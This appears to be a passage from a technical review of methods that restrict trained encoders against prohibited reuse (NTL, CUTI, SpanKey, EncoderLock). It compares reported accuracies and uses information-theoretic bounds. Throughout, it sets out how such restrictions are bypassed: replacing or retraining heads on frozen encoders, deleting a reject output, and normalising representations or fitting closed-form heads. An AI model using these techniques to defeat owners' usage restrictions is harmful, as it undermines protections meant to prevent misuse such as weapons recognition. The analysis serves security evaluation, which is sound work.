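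Whether a correct answer is due to the encoder or the head hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse the encoder, since the answer is equally useful either way. The distinction matters more to an owner who wants to know what to fix. If the encoder merely preserves the image and a large head learns the prohibited task from that, the owner's training has contributed nothing that the reuser could not get from the image itself. A comparison with training from scratch tests much the same thing, and Ding and colleagues and *Non-transferable Pruning* use that comparison instead of control tasks.

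Selectivity attributes all control accuracy to the head, but the representation may also make memorising easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper had suggested that it was the most selective probe. If control accuracy depended only on the head, it should be similar on any representation. But Hewitt and Liang found that the selectivity of a linear head on ELMo rose from 26.0 on the first layer to 31.4 on the second. They suggest that the identity of a word is easier to read from the first layer.

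Control tasks also need something that recurs in the test data for the head to memorise. Words recur, but a photograph normally appears only once, so giving it a random label teaches the head nothing about the test photographs. The control labels therefore have to depend on a shared feature that the head might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models, using one set of random labels that depends only on a state's position in a chain of reasoning and another that shuffles the real labels within each position. Someone testing an image encoder could similarly assign random labels by background colour or by camera.

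### A bound on every head

An owner who wants a guarantee against all heads, including ones that nobody has tried, needs a limit on the mutual information between representation and class. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects that limit to accuracy. If some head is wrong with probability e on a task with C classes, then

H(y | z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(C − 1),

where H(y | z) is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the representation is known, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The first term on the right is the uncertainty about whether the head is wrong. The second covers which of the other classes is correct when it is. With equally common classes, I(z; y) = log₂ C − H(y | z), so

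I(z; y) ≥ log₂ C − h(e) − e log₂(C − 1).

Take ten balanced classes and a head with 20% accuracy, so that e = 0.8. The right-hand side is

3.322 − 0.722 − 0.8 × 3.170 = 0.064 bits.

Any head that beats 20% proves that the representation carries more than 0.064 bits about the class. Conversely, if the representation carries no more than that, no head of any size can beat 20%. This is under 2% of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class, and stricter ceilings leave room for far less:

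| Guaranteed ceiling on accuracy | Most information the representation may carry |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 bits |
| 20% | 0.064 bits |
| 11% | 0.0008 bits |

Exceeding the limit removes the guarantee but does not mean a good head exists. For example, a representation that encodes only whether a digit is in the group 0–4 or the group 5–9 carries a full bit of information, but it leaves five equally likely digits, so the best possible accuracy is 20%.

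Experiments with a few heads cannot show that an encoder meets the limit, because each trained head gives only a lower bound on the information in the representation. If the best of sixteen heads scores 18% on a balanced ten-class task, Fano's inequality implies that the representation carries at least 0.043 bits about the class. It could still carry all 3.32 bits needed to identify the class, in a form that none of the sixteen heads can use. Measuring the information directly is also impractical because, as Xu and colleagues note, mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for high-dimensional vectors.

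V-information is easier to estimate, and its estimation error has a proven bound that shrinks as the sample grows. But the bound applies to one family of heads at a time and is loose at this scale. For heads that never give a class less than 1% probability, one of the bound's two terms alone is about 0.36 bits with 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, more than five times the limit for a 20% ceiling.

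Ordinary encoders are also unlikely to meet the limit. If an encoder shrinks the differences between prohibited classes by a factor of a million, every head in a test may fail. But no information is lost as long as the differences survive rounding, and a head can scale them back up. A vector of 512 32-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits, and the owner would have to show that almost none of them depend on the class. That requires a proof about the encoder itself, for example that it gives all prohibited inputs the same vector or adds enough random noise to mask the differences between classes.

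## What happened when restricted models were given new heads

NTL and CUTI both make a model's own head no better than guessing on prohibited data. To test whether the encoder was still usable, Ding and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of networks restricted by each method and replaced the dense layers with new ones trained on prohibited images. They ran these tests as a comparison for their own method, EncoderLock.

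The networks were VGG-11 image classifiers with 133 million weights, and the data came from five datasets of digits. MNIST and USPS contain greyscale handwritten digits. The other three are in colour: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds) and a set of computer-generated digits. Ding and colleagues trained the new heads on 10% of the training data and measured their accuracy on the full test sets.

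### NTL and CUTI on nine pairs of digit sets

The figures below are accuracies of new heads, in per cent. The authorised figures come from heads trained on authorised data. In the pairs at the top, NTL removed the largest share of the original accuracy on the prohibited domain.

| Authorised → prohibited | Prohibited: original | after NTL | after CUTI | Authorised: original | after NTL | after CUTI |
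|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST-M | 65.2 | 12.8 | 33.7 | 97.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |
| USPS → synthetic | 87.1 | 28.2 | 77.7 | 97.9 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 68.2 | 33.7 | 56.1 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| Synthetic → MNIST-M | 71.5 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 99.8 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| MNIST → USPS | 96.4 | 78.1 | 93.6 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| MNIST-M → USPS | 94.7 | 77.3 | 90.6 | 94.2 | 81.6 | 66.6 |
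| Synthetic → MNIST | 97.1 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 87.1 |
| SVHN → USPS | 92.7 | 88.4 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 62.1 |
| SVHN → MNIST-M | 71.5 | 72.6 | 61.5 | 94.0 | 77.8 | 65.4 |

In most pairs, a new head recovered much of what the restriction was supposed to remove. Averaged over the nine pairs, new heads scored 82.7% on the original encoders, 74.1% after CUTI and 59.8% after NTL. CUTI left more than half of the original accuracy in every pair. In the last row, the NTL encoder scored 1.1 points higher on the prohibited digits than the unrestricted one. That difference is probably noise, since Ding and colleagues give one figure per cell and no spread over repeated runs.

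NTL did work in some cases. A new head on the USPS encoder restricted against MNIST-M scored 12.8%, barely better than guessing. NTL also removed more than half of the original accuracy in the next two rows. In these three pairs, the authorised digits are greyscale and the prohibited ones are in colour, which is true of none of the other six. An encoder that has to read digits on coloured backgrounds probably needs features that also work for grey digits, so training cannot destroy those features without reducing accuracy on the authorised digits. If the authorised digits are all grey, the encoder can lose its ability to handle colour and still read them well. Nine pairs are too few to establish this, but it would explain why the same method looks strong in some rows and useless in others.

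The results for domains that were neither authorised nor prohibited partly fit this explanation. When USPS was authorised and MNIST-M prohibited, NTL also cut new-head accuracy on synthetic digits from 87.1% to 33.8% and on SVHN from 58.2% to 19.3%. Accuracy on MNIST, which is greyscale, fell only from 97.7% to 93.4%. The size of the drop therefore tracked whether the images were in colour rather than whether their domain was prohibited.

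Another pair is harder to explain by the penalty for good answers on prohibited data. With MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited, accuracy fell by 18 points on USPS but by 31 points on both MNIST-M and synthetic digits, neither of which was the target. Some of the drop may therefore come from other parts of the NTL training. Repeating the training without the penalty would separate the two effects, but Ding and colleagues report no such control.

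CUTI had the opposite side effect in the same pair. On synthetic digits, a third domain, a new head reached 86.5% accuracy with the restricted encoder, compared with 69.6% with the unrestricted one.

### What the restrictions cost on authorised data

Both methods also reduced average accuracy on the domain that the owner wants to keep. Across the nine pairs, new heads trained on authorised data lost an average of 8.8 points after NTL and 13.6 after CUTI. In five of the pairs, CUTI reduced accuracy more on the authorised domain than on the prohibited one. The worst case was SVHN restricted against USPS, where authorised accuracy fell from 94.0% to 62.1% while prohibited accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3%. The Protection Performance Index for that encoder is 0.67, compared with 1 for an unrestricted encoder.

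These losses are much larger than those Hong and colleagues measured in their benchmark. On pairs of digit sets, with a slightly deeper network, VGG-13, authorised accuracy fell by 2.1 points with NTL and 0.8 with CUTI. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Hong and colleagues used the models' own heads and averaged over a different selection of pairs. They also tried five values of each method's settings around the original ones and kept the best. Still, the gap between CUTI's 0.8-point loss in their benchmark and its 13.6-point loss in the nine-pair comparison could mean that the CUTI models in the latter were poorly tuned.

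That matters because Ding and colleagues were promoting a competing method, EncoderLock, which appears beside NTL and CUTI in all of these comparisons. The figures may still be right, but a badly tuned baseline would favour the new method, and an independent replication would be stronger evidence than more pairs from the same team. *Non-transferable Pruning* also reports a CUTI result, but it is not independent, because all four of its authors worked on EncoderLock. The best figure there for MNIST restricted against USPS is 73%, some 20 points below the 93.6% in the nine-pair comparison.

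Ding and colleagues also report inconsistent new-head accuracy on SVHN for the unrestricted encoder trained on synthetic digits, giving 90.4% in one place and 53.8% in others. If 53.8% is correct, NTL and CUTI appear to have left SVHN accuracy about the same or improved it, but if 90.4% is correct, they reduced it severely. The table above is unaffected because SVHN was not the prohibited domain in those comparisons.

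### Why the prohibited classes stayed separable

Ding and colleagues explain the recovered accuracy by plotting the representations. For the pair MNIST-M → USPS, they used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours tend to stay close, and coloured each point by its true class. The USPS digits still clustered by class after NTL, and the clusters were clearer after CUTI. This matches the accuracies for the pair, which were 77.3% after NTL and 90.6% after CUTI.

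It also fits their objection that NTL's distance term can leave the prohibited classes far apart. But the picture covers only one pair, on which NTL did poorly. A similar picture for USPS → MNIST-M, where the new head failed, would be more informative because it could show whether NTL had merged the classes or only arranged them in a way the new head could not use.

### Whether the encoder helped the reuser

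High accuracy after a restriction does not by itself show that the encoder helped the reuser. A tenth of USPS's roughly 7,300 training images gives about 730 labels, and digits are easy to learn, so a network trained from scratch might also do well. Ding and colleagues do not report a train-from-scratch baseline with these results. As a rough comparison, the small network that Yan trained from scratch on MNIST reached 88.9% accuracy with 500 labels and 93.4% with 1,000.

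If USPS is about as easy, NTL's 77.3% and 78.1% on USPS would be worse than the reuser could achieve without the encoder. NTL would then have met the condition on prohibited accuracy in Ding and colleagues' proposed security criterion, in two pairs that look like failures. It would still have missed their 2% limit on authorised losses in both, though only just in the MNIST pair. CUTI's 90.6% to 93.6% on USPS would be close to the baseline, so those encoders may have offered little beyond a saving in computation. This is an inference across two datasets and two networks, and it does not extend to the pairs with MNIST-M, where the digits are harder and a tenth of the data is several thousand labels.

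The nine pairs establish, more narrowly, that one head can do no better than guessing on prohibited data while another head on the same encoder scores above 90%. Results differ by tens of points depending on which of the two methods and which pair of domains is used.

### Retraining only the last layer

The benchmark by Hong and colleagues at first seems to support the opposite conclusion. They attacked networks restricted with five methods: NTL; CUTI; CUPI, which has the same kind of output penalty as CUTI; H-NTL, which trains the network to answer prohibited images by their style instead of their content; and SOPHON, which simulates an attacker's retraining while it applies the restriction. The attacks used 10% of the labelled training data and up to 50 passes through it. An ordinary network scored 65.7% on the same data, CIFAR and STL photographs, without any attack.

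Two of the four attacks retrain only the last dense layer and so leave the encoder frozen. The other two retrain the whole network, so they are not cases of new-head reuse. The table gives percentage accuracy on the prohibited domain.

| Method | Before attack | Last layer only, random start | Last layer only, owner's weights | Whole network, random last layer | Whole network, owner's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
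| NTL | 9.9 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 37.8 | 17.6 |
| CUTI | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 8.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 53.3 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 16.8 | 24.5 | 68.5 | 72.9 |
| CUPI | 11.3 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 53.1 | 58.4 |

Retraining the last layer failed against all five methods. These attacks kept the earlier dense layers, which the digit tests replaced, and a restriction in those layers would survive them. That may explain why the results differ from the digit results, at least for CUTI, but the two experiments also used different images and networks. Neither team attached heads at both places on the same network, which would show whether the difference depends on where the head is attached.

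The attacks may have been weak. For SOPHON, a freshly trained last layer scored 16.8%, worse than the 24.8% of the head it replaced. Training could have found the old weights, so a well-fitted layer would not normally do worse. Hong and colleagues also list no result for an ordinary network under the same attacks, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the 10% is due to the restriction and how much to the way the last layer was trained.

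CUTI gives the clearest reason to doubt that a model is robustly restricted just because retraining fails. Two attacks retrained its whole network on labelled prohibited images and reached at most 15.9% accuracy on the prohibited domain. In one of them, accuracy on the authorised domain also fell from 85.1% to 10.1%. A network that guesses on everything looks more like a failed training run than a robust restriction. Two attacks that used less information did far better on the same CUTI model. TransNTL retrains the network on a small set of authorised images and trains it to give the same answers when those images are slightly altered. It reached 61.0% on the prohibited domain without using any prohibited images. PLUE, a method for adapting a network to unlabelled images, reached 63.8%. Both results are close to the 65.7% of an ordinary network.

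So most of the ability could still be recovered from the CUTI weights, but the labelled attacks did not recover it. One possible cause is that the layers before the last one output zero for nearly all prohibited images, as in the example with u and v. VGG networks replace negative values with zero, and a unit stuck at zero passes no training signal back to earlier layers. Retraining the whole network on prohibited images would then achieve as little as retraining only the last layer. Hong and colleagues do not report the values inside the networks, so this remains a guess. A reuser could check it in minutes and, if it is right, avoid the problem by cutting the network a few layers earlier.

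### SpanKey: a secret key and a reject class

Yan's SpanKey restricts a model by key, and its tests include the most complete recovery from a frozen encoder in this literature so far. The owner chooses a secret matrix B with a few rows, each as long as the layer that the key will act on. A valid key is any weighted sum of those rows,

k = αᵀB,

and the network receives new random weights α at every use. At certain layers, the key rescales the internal values h:

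h′ = h ⊙ (1 + γ tanh(k)).

Here ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number, tanh squeezes each number in the key to between −1 and 1, and γ sets the strength. With γ = 0.5, the setting for the MNIST classifier, a key multiplies each internal value by a number between 0.5 and 1.5. Without a key, the values pass through unscaled.

Valid keys occupy a tiny part of the space of possible keys. The MNIST classifier has eight rows in B, so for a layer with 3,136 values, a random wrong key has, on average, 99.7% of its squared length in directions that no valid key uses. But a network's output doesn't necessarily depend on whether the key is valid. When Yan trained an MNIST classifier only to answer correctly with valid keys, it scored 99.2% with a valid key, 99.1% with a wrong one and 99.3% with none. Yan calls this key absorption. The later layers become insensitive to the rescaling because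 nothing in the training rewards sensitivity to it.

The remedy is an output-level restriction. Yan gives the head an eleventh output, "reject", and trains the network to choose it whenever the key is wrong:

L = L_valid + λ · L_reject, with L_reject = −ln p_reject.

L_valid is the usual classification error with a valid key, and λ was 0.1. Yan also ran a control on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in which "valid" and "wrong" keys were random draws from the same distribution. That network scored 89.5% with "valid" keys and 89.4% with "wrong" ones and never rejected anything, so the secret subspace makes rejection learnable.

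Yan compared the reject class with a penalty that pushes wrong-key answers towards equal probabilities for every class. On CIFAR-10, that penalty lowered accuracy with a valid key from 89.8% to 79.2%, while accuracy with the reject class was 90.3%. Yan attributes the difference to the network being able to satisfy the reject penalty by raising the reject score, without reordering the scores of the ten real classes. This helps paying users, but it also helps an attacker, since the correct class may still score highest among those ten.

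One of Yan's variants comes close to demonstrating this. It leaves the ten-class head unchanged and puts the rejection signal in a separate output. That signal worked almost perfectly, but the ten-class head still scored 86.2% with a wrong key and 78.6% with none, compared with 88.2% with a valid key. Anyone who has the weights can ignore the extra output and use the ten-class head without labels or training.

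### Replacing SpanKey's head

Yan then attacked the MNIST classifier with the reject class, assuming that the attacker had the weights but knew neither B nor where the key acts. Without a key, the model rejected 99.2% of the test digits and classified 0.9% correctly. Training had penalised only wrong keys, so the rejection of keyless inputs was a side effect. It was also unstable, since in another of Yan's tests on an MNIST classifier of this kind, the model rejected 81.7% of keyless inputs and classified 18.3% correctly.

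In both tests the two percentages add up to about 100, so the model correctly classified almost every digit it did not reject. Those digits may have been the easy ones, but the figures are what one would expect if the ten class scores were still accurate and the reject score was overriding them.

The next attack removed the reject output, froze the encoder and trained the remaining ten-class head without a key for ten passes through the labelled digits. The table compares its accuracy (in per cent) at five label budgets with that of training from scratch and of the attack that cuts the network after its first convolutional layer.

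| Labels | Head replaced, encoder frozen | Linear head after first layer | Larger head after first layer | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| 100 | 98.7 | 67.5 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| 500 | 98.8 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.0 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 93.4 |
| 5,000 | 99.1 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 96.9 |

A new head trained on 50 labels, about five per digit, reached 97.9% on this classifier, about one point below the 99.0% a valid key gives. Retraining the encoder as well also gave 97.9%. Yan therefore ranks head replacement as the most serious threat and says that SpanKey cannot withstand an attacker with leaked weights and a little labelled data.

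The replacement head that reached 97.9% started from the old head's weights for the ten digits, so some of its 33-point lead over training from scratch may come from the old head rather than the encoder. The attack is realistic for someone with leaked weights, who would have the old head too, but not for a customer who receives only representations. Starting the new head from random weights would have separated the two contributions. With 5,000 labels, the new head still beat training from scratch by 2.2 points. This is somewhat better evidence for the encoder, because a head trained on that many examples depends less on its starting weights.

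Yan also omits the simplest version of the attack, which is to delete the reject output without any training. The accuracy of that attack would show how much the 50 labels contributed. If the ten class scores were already in the right order, accuracy might have been close to 97.9% before training, and someone with no labelled data could then bypass the restriction.

### Cutting after the first layer

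Heads attached after the first convolutional layer did worse than training from scratch at every number of labels. Yan attributes this to contamination by the key.

There are two difficulties with this. First, an attacker without B supplies no key, so the first layer's output depends only on the image and cannot contain a key signal. If there is contamination, it must be in the filters that the layer learned. Second, those filters cannot have destroyed much information about the digits. The later layers receive only the first layer's output, and with a replaced head they reach 97.9% without a key. By the data-processing inequality, the information they use must have been present in that output, although it was harder to extract there with few labels.

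The simpler explanation, that one frozen layer computes too little, may be enough. Confirming it would require making the same cut in an unprotected network. Either way, the keys are unlikely to have a strong effect, because the gaps are small at larger label budgets (1.1 points for the linear head with 5,000 labels).

### Language models

Yan also applied the reject class to two language models, GPT-2 (124 million weights) and Qwen2.5 (about 500 million). In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they scored 90.1% and 94.5% with a valid key and rejected every input with a wrong one. A third experiment used GPT-2 to generate text, with a penalty that pushes the model towards giving every possible next word the same probability when it has no key. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words at each step, was 14.8 with a valid key and about 42,000 without one.

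Yan ran the bypass tests only on the MNIST classifier, so how the review classifiers respond to a new head is unknown. They compute their answers with a single linear layer on the representation of the last word, plus a reject output, and the same arrangement failed on MNIST. A fair test would also need a different baseline, the public original with the same new head. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 are free to download, so nobody would train a language model from scratch to classify film reviews, and the restricted encoder would be worth attacking only if the owner's training had added something that the original lacks.

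## Training the encoder against changing heads

NTL, CUTI and SpanKey each train a network together with one head, which a reuser then throws away. Ding and colleagues designed EncoderLock to address this kind of reuse, and it trains the encoder against one new head after another. Its main version needs labelled examples of the prohibited data, though other versions work from unlabelled images or a written description.

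### How one round works

The owner starts with a finished encoder and two heads, one for the authorised task and one for the prohibited task. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Choose weights. On a batch of images from each domain, compute how steeply each loss changes with each encoder weight w. Score the weight by the ratio |∂L_proh/∂w| ÷ |∂L_auth/∂w|, and add the 100 highest-scoring weights to those from earlier rounds.
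2. Change only the chosen weights, in the direction that lowers the EncoderLock loss.
3. Freeze the encoder, discard the prohibited head and train another on the prohibited data, starting from random weights.
4. Measure the new head's accuracy on other prohibited images. Stop if it is below a chosen target. Otherwise, start the next round with the new head.

The default limit is 100 rounds. The first step relies on large networks having more weights than they need and on different domains depending on different weights. Each weight's score is its gradient on prohibited data divided by its gradient on authorised data, so a weight with gradients of 0.4 and 0.001 scores 400. Changing that weight should hurt the prohibited task and have little effect on the authorised one. However, a weight with gradients of 0.00004 and 0.0000001 also scores 400, although it barely affects either task.

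### The penalty

The second step minimises

L = L_auth + log(1 + α · L_auth / L_proh),

where log is the natural logarithm and α is 1,000 by default. Suppose the authorised loss is 0.05. If the current head classifies prohibited images well, with a loss of 0.2, the penalty is log(1 + 1,000 × 0.25) = 5.5. If the prohibited loss rises to 2.3, the value for an even guess among ten classes, the penalty falls to log(1 + 1,000 × 0.0217) = 3.1.

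The penalty falls more slowly as the prohibited loss rises. An increase of 0.01 in the prohibited loss lowers the penalty by about 0.05 when that loss is 0.2, but by only 0.004 when it is 2.3. The penalty also cannot fall below zero. EncoderLock therefore does not need NTL's caps, and its loss cannot fall without limit as CUTI's can.

Because the penalty depends on a ratio, it also protects the authorised task. If the authorised loss rises by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.06, the prohibited loss must also rise by a fifth to keep the penalty unchanged. Ding and colleagues criticise earlier penalties for depending only on the prohibited loss, which can outweigh an authorised loss that is already close to zero.

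When α · L_auth is much larger than L_proh, the penalty is roughly log α + log L_auth − log L_proh, so α only adds a constant and its exact value hardly affects training. This may be why authorised accuracy held up at every value of α tested.

### Why a succession of heads changes the encoder

The full objective is a minimax problem:

min over φ, max over θ, of L(φ, θ), with at most M encoder weights changed.

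Here φ stands for the encoder's weights and θ for those of the prohibited head. L is largest when the prohibited error is lowest, so the inner maximisation is a search for the best head a reuser could find. The minimax objective is therefore meant to raise the lowest error any head can reach, whereas an ordinary output penalty raises the error of only one head.

The loss still depends only on a head's outputs, but training can no longer reduce it by damaging the head, because the second step changes only the encoder's weights. The third step then replaces the head with one that can compensate for damage to the encoder as far as any head can.

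In the earlier two-number example, a newly trained head would read the class from the second number and ignore the first. Lowering the loss would then push the representations of the prohibited "+" and "−" inputs towards each other along the second number. If they passed each other, the next head would learn the reversed signs, so training would continue. It would stop once the representations were too close for a new head to separate.

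The procedure only approximates the minimax problem. Each round trains one head from one random start, then updates the encoder against that head while keeping the head fixed. The heads also get little training. For ResNet-18 with MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited, training the head took an average of 2.3 seconds, apparently per round, on one graphics processor. Someone reusing the encoder can train a head for much longer.

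A related weakness is that the stopping rule counts a head's failure as success whether the encoder no longer represents the prohibited classes or the head's training went wrong. Repeating the rounds until a head fails could therefore produce an encoder that resists only heads trained in one way.

It is also unclear how much the changing heads contribute. Ding and colleagues varied α and the number of weights per round but did not report a version that keeps the same prohibited head throughout, so EncoderLock's advantage over NTL and CUTI could come partly from its penalty or its choice of weights.

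### Results on digits

The main experiments cover every ordered pair of the five digit datasets, on both VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The table gives new-head accuracy in per cent before and after EncoderLock. Each figure for prohibited data is an average over the other four datasets.

| Authorised set | VGG-11: prohibited | VGG-11: authorised | ResNet-18: prohibited | ResNet-18: authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
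| MNIST | 69.5 → 14.8 | 99.5 → 99.3 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 99.5 → 99.1 |
| USPS | 77.1 → 15.1 | 97.9 → 94.9 | 61.6 → 12.7 | 96.1 → 95.7 |
| SVHN | 89.1 → 20.9 | 94.0 → 90.5 | 86.1 → 11.7 | 91.1 → 90.1 |
| MNIST-M | 83.3 → 20.7 | 94.2 → 92.7 | 79.3 → 15.6 | 91.5 → 90.4 |
| Synthetic | 88.2 → 30.3 | 99.8 → 98.9 | 85.9 → 14.9 | 99.4 → 97.8 |

New heads scored below 20% in 14 of the 20 pairs on VGG-11 and in 17 of 20 on ResNet-18. Training changed less than 0.08% of the weights on average. The worst result on both networks was for synthetic digits restricted against SVHN, where a new head reached 41.4% on VGG-11 and 30.7% on ResNet-18.

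These drops are much larger than those from NTL or CUTI. On the nine directly comparable pairs, new heads averaged 18.8% accuracy on prohibited data after EncoderLock, against 59.8% after NTL and 74.1% after CUTI. Accuracy on authorised data fell by an average of 1.4 points with EncoderLock, 8.8 with NTL and 13.6 with CUTI. Even if the NTL and CUTI models were poorly tuned, better tuning would have to lower their accuracy on prohibited data by at least 40 points to match EncoderLock.

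Results vary between runs. For SVHN restricted against MNIST-M on VGG-11, Ding and colleagues report a new-head accuracy of 32.2% in one table and 14.6% in another. They don't explain the difference, but it suggests a single figure for a pair of datasets could be off by many points.

EncoderLock passed the comparison with training from scratch on three pairs (MNIST → USPS, USPS → MNIST and MNIST-M → USPS), all on VGG-11, and lost no more than 0.25% accuracy on the authorised sets. But a small network can learn the prohibited digits in these pairs without any encoder, which makes the baseline easy to stay below. There is no such comparison for the pairs with SVHN or MNIST-M as the prohibited set, which include those with the highest remaining accuracies.

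### A larger encoder

Ding and colleagues also applied EncoderLock to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Facebook had trained the transformer on a large photograph collection without using labels. The authorised data was ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Classification with the original encoder was 87.3% accurate on this set. Each new head was a single dense layer.

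| Prohibited set | Prohibited: original | Prohibited: restricted | Authorised: restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 73.5 | 10.5 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 75.0 | 36.7 | 86.8 |
| MNIST (10 classes) | 92.1 | 47.6 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 53.3 | 12.1 | 82.6 |

Only the STL-10 result is close to guessing. On MNIST, the new head still classified almost half of the digits correctly, and on CIFAR-100 it did about 12 times better than chance. The method clearly makes this encoder less useful for prohibited tasks, but the effect is much less complete than on the digit networks.

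MNIST is also a poor test of whether the restriction would deter anyone. Yan's small network, trained from scratch on 5,000 labelled digits, reached 96.9%, higher than a new head reached even on the unrestricted transformer. A reuser who wanted to read digits therefore had little reason to use this encoder. Photographs are a more relevant case, because a good encoder for them can greatly reduce the data and training a reuser needs.

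A test closer to the weapons concern used ImageNette as the authorised set and photographs of military vehicles as the prohibited set. On ResNet-18, EncoderLock cut accuracy on the vehicles from 60.6% to 11.5%, while accuracy on ImageNette fell from 96.6% to 94.2%. On the vision transformer, a new head reached 21.6% on the vehicles.

### Tasks that resemble the authorised one

A reuser's task may have different classes from the owner's. When MNIST was authorised and CIFAR-100 prohibited, the accuracy of a new head on VGG-11 fell to 1.19%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. When EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes, was prohibited instead, accuracy fell only to 32.04%, about 15 times what guessing would give.

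EMNIST contains digits as well as letters, and an encoder that still works on MNIST digits will probably also work on EMNIST digits, which look the same. If EMNIST's 47 classes are equally common, a head that recognised only the ten digits would score 21%. The owner can't remove the encoder's ability to distinguish digits without damaging the authorised task.

Ding and colleagues measured how alike the datasets are by passing them through a standard image classifier and comparing the directions of the resulting vectors, with 1 meaning identical. MNIST and EMNIST scored 0.94, MNIST and USPS 0.71, and MNIST and CIFAR-100 0.45. But similarity doesn't explain every result. Synthetic digits are closer to USPS (0.89) than to SVHN (0.77), yet EncoderLock worked much better against USPS.

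### Damage to other domains

For each pair, the nine-pair comparison also covers the three digit sets that were neither authorised nor prohibited. EncoderLock reduced average accuracy on these sets the most: new heads averaged 79.9% on the original encoders, 75.0% after CUTI, 62.8% after NTL and 57.7% after EncoderLock. These averages exclude the two results with the inconsistent SVHN baseline.

The losses in accuracy were sometimes almost total. When SVHN was authorised and USPS prohibited, accuracy on MNIST fell from 95.3% to 12.0%. When MNIST-M was prohibited instead, accuracy fell to 17.3% on MNIST but stayed at 93.1% on USPS. MNIST-M takes its digits from MNIST, which may be why accuracy fell much further on MNIST than on USPS, although both contain grey digits.

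Ding and colleagues still say EncoderLock has the smallest impact on these domains. They base this on the Protection Performance Index, with the third domain in place of the authorised one, so the index can hide losses on the third domain too. With MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited, accuracy on synthetic digits fell from 69.6% to 14.5% after EncoderLock and to 38.6% after NTL. EncoderLock's index is nevertheless higher, at 2.4 against 0.7 for NTL, because EncoderLock also cut USPS accuracy to 8.5%.

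Some of this damage may be welcome to an owner who wants to rule out a broad kind of use. In the military-vehicle test, accuracy fell more on images of weapons than on images of ordinary vehicles or animals. A possible reason comes from a heat map of the regions that most influenced the answer for one photograph of a tank. The original encoder relied on the gun barrel, while the restricted one relied on the track, and the new head mistook the tank for a support vehicle. This suggests that the training had removed a feature that guns and tanks share, though one photograph is only an illustration.

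### Sixteen heads with four accuracies

The most direct evidence that EncoderLock resists different heads comes from a test in which Ding and colleagues attached sixteen head designs to a VGG-11 encoder, with MNIST as the authorised dataset and USPS as the prohibited one. But the heads produced just four different scores on USPS, and each score matches the share of one digit in the test set. Stanford University publishes the number of USPS images per digit, and *zip.test* (2019), a help page for the statistics package ElemStatLearn, lists the same counts.

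| New-head accuracy | Number of heads | Digit with the same share | Images of that digit, out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.89% | 12 | 0 | 359 |
| 13.15% | 2 | 1 | 264 |
| 9.87% | 1 | 2 | 198 |
| 8.47% | 1 | 6 | 170 |

These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The ten digits have nine different counts, between 147 and 359. If a head's number of correct answers were equally likely to be anywhere in that range, it would match one of the nine about 4% of the time, and four matches would occur about three times in a million. The natural explanation is that each head gave the same answer to every image.

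In the main experiments, the default head also scored 8.47%, the share of sixes, both for this pair and for synthetic digits restricted against USPS on ResNet-18. For USPS restricted against MNIST on VGG-11, the score was 11.35%, which is the share of ones in MNIST's test set (1,135 of 10,000 images). Most of the other results match no class share, so heads that always predict one class do not account for all of EncoderLock's success.

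A head can give a constant answer because the encoder's output doesn't distinguish the images. If the encoder gives every prohibited image the same vector, the best any head can do is learn which digit is most common and always choose it. In USPS that digit is 0, with 1,194 of the 7,291 training images. The twelve heads that scored 17.89% always chose 0.

The other four heads did not. The two that always answered "1" might have had an unlucky sample. They presumably trained on a tenth of the data, and a random tenth contains more ones than zeros about one time in ten. But it would contain more twos than zeros, or more sixes than zeros, less than one time in a thousand, so a properly fitted head would not settle on 2 or 6. At least two of the sixteen heads had therefore probably not trained properly. If so, training may also have failed for some of the twelve that settled on 0.

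This weakens the evidence from the sixteen designs, because they may share a single fault in how they trained and so may not be independent attempts to find the prohibited classes. The tests with more labels have the same problem. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy stayed low even when the reuser had all the prohibited data, but a head stuck on one answer gains little from more examples.

### Lost information or failed training

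Since the same sixteen designs learned the authorised digits well, the problem must come from how the encoder represents prohibited images. The encoder may have merged the digits, or kept them apart in a form that ordinary training handles badly.

Suppose one number in the representation is 100.000 for one class and 100.001 for another. A linear head needs a weight of 5,000 on that number to give the two classes scores that differ by 5. Ding and colleagues trained the heads with Adam, a common method that typically changes each weight by about the learning rate at each step. At a rate of 0.001, the weight would take about five million steps to reach 5,000. They stopped training when results had not improved for a set period, so training would end long before the head could use the difference.

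A reuser could easily fix this by subtracting the average from each number and dividing by the standard deviation, which would turn the two values into −1 and +1. A weight of 2.5 would then be enough, and Adam would reach it in about 2,500 steps. This rescaling needs no labels and no access to the encoder's weights.

Closed-form fitting avoids the training problem altogether. Ridge regression, for example, computes a linear head in one calculation:

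W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY.

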